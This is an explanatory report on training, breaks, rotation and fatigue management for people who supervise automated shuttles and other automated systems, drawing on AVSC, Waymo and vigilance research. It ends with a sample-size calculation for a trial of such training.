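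### A course for one shuttle operator

Suppose an experienced bus driver is about to start supervising a shuttle like the ones in Linköping, and knows the road but has no experience with automated vehicles.

The course should start with a list of the shuttle's known failures. AVSC asks companies to keep a list of each system's limitations and review it with the crew at least daily, along with any changes from software updates. For training, each entry also needs to describe the failure as the operator would see it. Her list might include these:

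| Failure | Where or when to expect it | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop for a harmless object | Snow, rain or falling leaves | Leaves blowing across the route |
| Cyclist the sensors have missed | Junctions and crossings | The shuttle keeps its speed as the cyclist approaches |
| Turn too close to the kerb | Tight bends | The shuttle starts the turn late |

Next, she should watch recordings of each failure alongside near-misses and normal trips through the same place. The normal trips show her where the shuttle usually starts to slow. AVSC recommends similar practice on a closed course, where people act out scripted situations that the vehicle is known to handle.

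Early signs give her more time to act. At 13 kilometres an hour, the shuttle covers 3.6 metres a second. If it normally starts to slow 20 metres before a crossing and this time doesn't, she has about five and a half seconds before it gets there. If she waits until it is 5 metres away, she has less than a second and a half.

She should then practise with planted failures and get feedback on her hits, misses and false alarms. AVSC recommends creating situations that the vehicle can't handle and running it with some of its systems impaired, but only on a closed course or in a simulator. Since feedback can make people reluctant to report doubtful targets, her instructor should explain that a gentle but unnecessary takeover is much better than hitting a cyclist. Early sessions can include many failures so that she learns quickly. Later ones should be long and mostly uneventful, or she may expect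 a failure every few minutes on the road.

The planted failures should include some that are not on her list, such as a shuttle pulling away while a passenger is still boarding. People who concentrate on expected events can miss obvious ones they don't expect, so she needs practice in taking over when a problem is one nobody has described. The list should also grow. AVSC recommends that crews report new kinds of event after each trip and that a separate team review them.

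The instructor should explain why each failure matters and make clear that the operator is responsible for stepping in. For instance, standing passengers can fall when the shuttle brakes hard. AVSC wants test drivers to expect failure, however well the vehicle has performed so far. The explanation should take minutes rather than hours, because nobody seems to have tested whether it helps by itself.

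Finally, operators need refresher training. AVSC recommends it for skills that drivers rarely use on the road, such as emergency manoeuvres, and suggests retraining drivers who return from a long absence. It also recommends frequent, unpredictable exercises that teach drivers to notice when their attention has drifted. A brief reminder halfway through a shift would also be easy to add.

### Can training overcome the limits of attention?

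Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, doubt that even a good course can do enough, because attention may have biological limits that training can't remove. They argue that employers blame lapses on poor training when the job demands more than anyone could sustain. They want employers to redesign the work instead, by rotating staff, limiting how long people watch, and adjusting the automation when sensors show that an operator has disengaged.

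A review led by Sharpe found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. In Sharpe's research on lifeguards, the decline began as early as five minutes into a watch. Experience, working memory and the number of swimmers all affected the decline, but none eliminated it. Experienced meditators train their attention directly, yet their attention still fluctuates and their performance eventually declines. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that such people have learned to manage a limited capacity well, rather than to exceed it.

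This fits Szalma's finding that trained students did better than untrained ones throughout a watch but declined just as fast. It fits less well with the results from the diamond plant, where the surveillance specialists' performance held steady for an hour and then improved.

Sharpe and colleagues also overstate what one of their numbers shows. They say that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance, because effect sizes in the review often exceeded 0.70. But that measure, partial eta squared, leaves out variation that other factors explain, which often includes stable differences between people. A value of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that time on task explains 70% of all the variation in performance.

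Motivation may also do more than they suggest. They compare the decline during a watch to the effects of sleep loss, which they say are hard to offset with motivation. But in a 1985 study by Horne and Pettitt, people paid for correct responses kept up their normal performance for as long as 36 hours without sleep. See (2014) cites the study in *Vigilance*, a review of research relevant to sentries.

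Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that hard limits on attention remain unproven, and they call for trials that compare redesigned work with attempts to enhance attention. Their argument is mainly about performance, so we can't infer from it whether training could make monitoring less tiring.

In 2012 and 2013, employees at Google, where the self-driving car company Waymo began, tried out a car that steered and controlled its speed on freeways but needed constant supervision. They had two hours of training on what the car could and couldn't do, and they knew they were being monitored. According to *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, every participant had shown clear inattention by the end of the trial, and some had fallen asleep at the wheel.

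Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes. Some of this gap is expected, since longer sessions give people more time to do something careless. But if the short sessions averaged ten minutes and people were equally careful throughout, the long ones would have to average about an hour and a half to reach 66%. The trial suggests that a short course on the car's abilities wasn't enough. It can't show whether a better course would have worked, because everyone had the same training.

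Employers can also combine training with redesigned work. Training may help an operator perform better at the start, and a break may help her return to that level. Some redesigns require training, since two people can't swap jobs halfway through a shift unless each knows both.

### Breaks, rotation and other changes to the work

Researchers tested the measures in this table on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them. The findings on breaks, rotation and lighting come from See's review.

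| Measure | Effect on performance | Effect on how people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | Higher sensitivity, but no reliable difference in the decline | No substantial difference in workload or stress |
| Five-minute break after 30 minutes | 9.9 missed defects in the next half hour, compared with 44.1 without a break | Not reported |
| Ten-minute break after every 30 minutes | Detection almost constant over 90 minutes | Not reported |
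| Alternating 30 minutes of watching with 30 minutes of other work | No decrement | Not reported |
| Phone conversations or a trivia game | No faster response in an emergency | Smaller loss of engagement |
| Brighter light | Faster work, but little change in accuracy | Less mental fatigue |

Breaks have better evidence than training for preventing a decline. The evidence for a five-minute break comes from a 1959 study by Colquhoun, in which inspectors checked items at a machine-set pace. Those who worked without a break missed more than four times as many defects in the second half hour. However, See doesn't report the inspectors' false alarms, so the break may have made them more willing to reject items as well as more alert.

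Bergum and Lehr tested the ten-minute breaks in 1963 with National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 lights that came on in sequence and had to notice when one failed to light. Performance declined as usual among those who worked for 90 minutes without a break, but not among those who had breaks, whether failures were common or rare.

Very short breaks are less dependable. In 2014, Ross, Russell and Helton gave people one-minute breaks after 20 and 30 minutes of a 40-minute watch. The first break partly restored their ability to tell targets from non-targets, but the second did not.

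See recommends a five-minute break, or half an hour of different work, after every 30 minutes of watching. AVSC suggests 15 minutes after every two hours as a starting point, which companies can adjust for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the vehicle and how rested the driver is. Over two hours of watching, See's five-minute breaks add up to 20 minutes, only slightly more than AVSC's 15. More importantly, See's schedule limits each period of watching to half an hour, which is about how long the decline usually seen in laboratory studies takes to run its course.

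Two shuttle operators could follow something close to See's schedule by sharing the work. A lap of the Linköping route takes about 17 minutes plus stops, so they could swap every second lap, with one supervising the driving while the other looks after passengers or does other work. But the operators in Linköping showed no decline in their checking over a shift, so an employer should test whether the extra changeovers are worthwhile.

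The table includes no fatigue ratings for breaks or rotation, though breaks probably make people less tired. In Boyce's 1970 lighting study, people worked on a demanding visual task for two hours and reported less mental fatigue at 2,000 to 4,000 lux, several times brighter than a typical office. Such lighting might suit a control room, but in a shuttle cabin it would make it harder for the operator to see the road at night.

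Waymo recommends giving operators something extra to do when they have had little interaction with the car. For instance, the operator might press a button on the steering wheel to answer a question from the car about driving conditions. If the operator misses several of these tasks, support staff may step in. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved drivers' performance and mental state, but only briefly, so the software has to repeat them. Operators can ignore a task whenever it would distract them from driving safely.

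### What companies and regulators recommend

Waymo's framework contains 20 measures to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue. Operators learn about sleep and the signs of tiredness. They rate their sleepiness at the start of a session and after breaks, on the same nine-point scale the Linköping operators used. A score of 6 or more is a sign that they should consider another break. A camera tracks their eyes and head, and remote observers judge how drowsy the operators look. Tired operators can move to off-road work, and those who are often tired may need retraining.

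Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the sleepiness ratings to judge performance, because operators would then have a reason to say they were alert. They describe the framework but do not compare fatigue or missed faults with and without it. They also say several of its methods need more research for this kind of work.

AVSC recommends having at least two people in the car during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. But Favaro and colleagues at Waymo warn that the second person may be busy, can't easily see the driver's face and may not want to report a colleague. Operators also tended to assume they were fine until the other person said otherwise. A second operator is therefore a poor substitute for breaks, though having one could make rotation possible.

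AVSC's guidance is voluntary, but SAE drew on it for *J3018* (2020), a standard for testing prototype vehicles on public roads. In 2021, AVSC reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how the self-driving car developer Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers. Such an audit can check a company's procedures, but it doesn't show whether they help drivers miss fewer faults.

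*Human Factors in CCTV Control Rooms*, a guide from CPNI, then the British government's advisory body on protective security, treats the selection and training of camera operators as one of three themes, alongside job design and how the organisation manages its staff. Professional Security covered the guide's publication in early 2014. In a passage quoted by Intersec's *Watching brief*, the guide warns that 12-hour shifts may be riskier for health and performance than eight-hour ones. Separate CPNI advice recommends regular training to keep security staff's knowledge and skills up to date.

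Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make similar proposals for people who oversee AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents can weaken the skills it requires, because people stop doing the work that maintains them. Frequent requests for approval can also lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve. They want employers to train overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and help them keep up their expertise. They also want developers to add deliberate pauses and make it easier for overseers to regain an understanding of what an agent is doing.

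Overseers probably need two kinds of training, one in recognising fatigue and one in recognising an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong, so practice with failures the training hasn't described would be especially important.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't prescribe a syllabus or a maximum watch length. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

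### A fair test of the course

In a fair test, researchers would teach all the operators to run the shuttle and then randomly divide them into three groups. One group would take the course on the shuttle's failures, another would spend the same time on general training, such as defensive driving, and the third would have no further training. If general training worked as well as the course on failures, knowing what to watch for would probably not explain the benefit. Comparing the course with no further training would show an employer what the course adds overall.

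The test should take place on a later day, in case the training itself is tiring. Each operator would supervise a simulated shuttle for two hours, with two planted faults in the first half hour and two in the last. Only one fault in each pair would be on the course's list. Researchers should vary which faults come early, so that they don't mistake a difference in difficulty for a change in attention.

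Researchers would also need to count false alarms fairly. The simulation could include 20 harmless events that resemble faults, half of them early and half late, such as a cyclist who approaches quickly but stops in time. Taking over from the shuttle during one of these would count as a false alarm. Researchers could then calculate sensitivity and caution for each group, though four faults are too few to score any one operator reliably.

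Operators would rate their tiredness, engagement and distress before and after the watch. Their employer should not see individual ratings, for the reason Favaro and colleagues give. Repeating the test a few months later would show how long any benefit lasted.

Researchers could also randomly assign half of each group to take a five-minute break after every 30 minutes. They could then compare training, breaks and the combination, which would be close to the kind of trial that Sharpe and colleagues want.

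### How many faults would the test need?

Suppose operators with general training catch 75% of the planted faults and those who took the course on failures catch 85%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The approximate number of planted faults needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

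The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The result is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or 247 faults per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 250, or about 63 watches per group with four faults per watch.

This calculation treats every fault as independent, but someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faults each operator sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs the following:

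| Watches per operator | Faults per operator | Faults per group | Operators per group | Watches per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 325 | 82 | 82 |
| 3 | 12 | 525 | 44 | 132 |
| 5 | 20 | 725 | 37 | 185 |

Testing the same operators repeatedly requires fewer people, but each must complete more watches. They may also learn to expect planted faults, which could make them more alert than they would be at work.

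The sample size for fatigue needs a separate calculation because fatigue is measured as a rating, not as faults caught or missed. If each operator completes one watch, about 63 operators per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in tiredness. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 174 per group.

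Testing whether training slows the decline in detection is harder. Suppose both groups catch 85% of faults early in the watch, but later the group that took the course catches 80% and the group with general training catches 70%. Their declines differ by 10 percentage points, the same size as the difference in the first calculation. But researchers now have to estimate four detection rates instead of two, so each group needs about 490 early faults and 490 late ones, or 245 watches. Comparing operators with their own earlier results would reduce the number needed somewhat, but few employers could run such a trial without pooling results with other companies.
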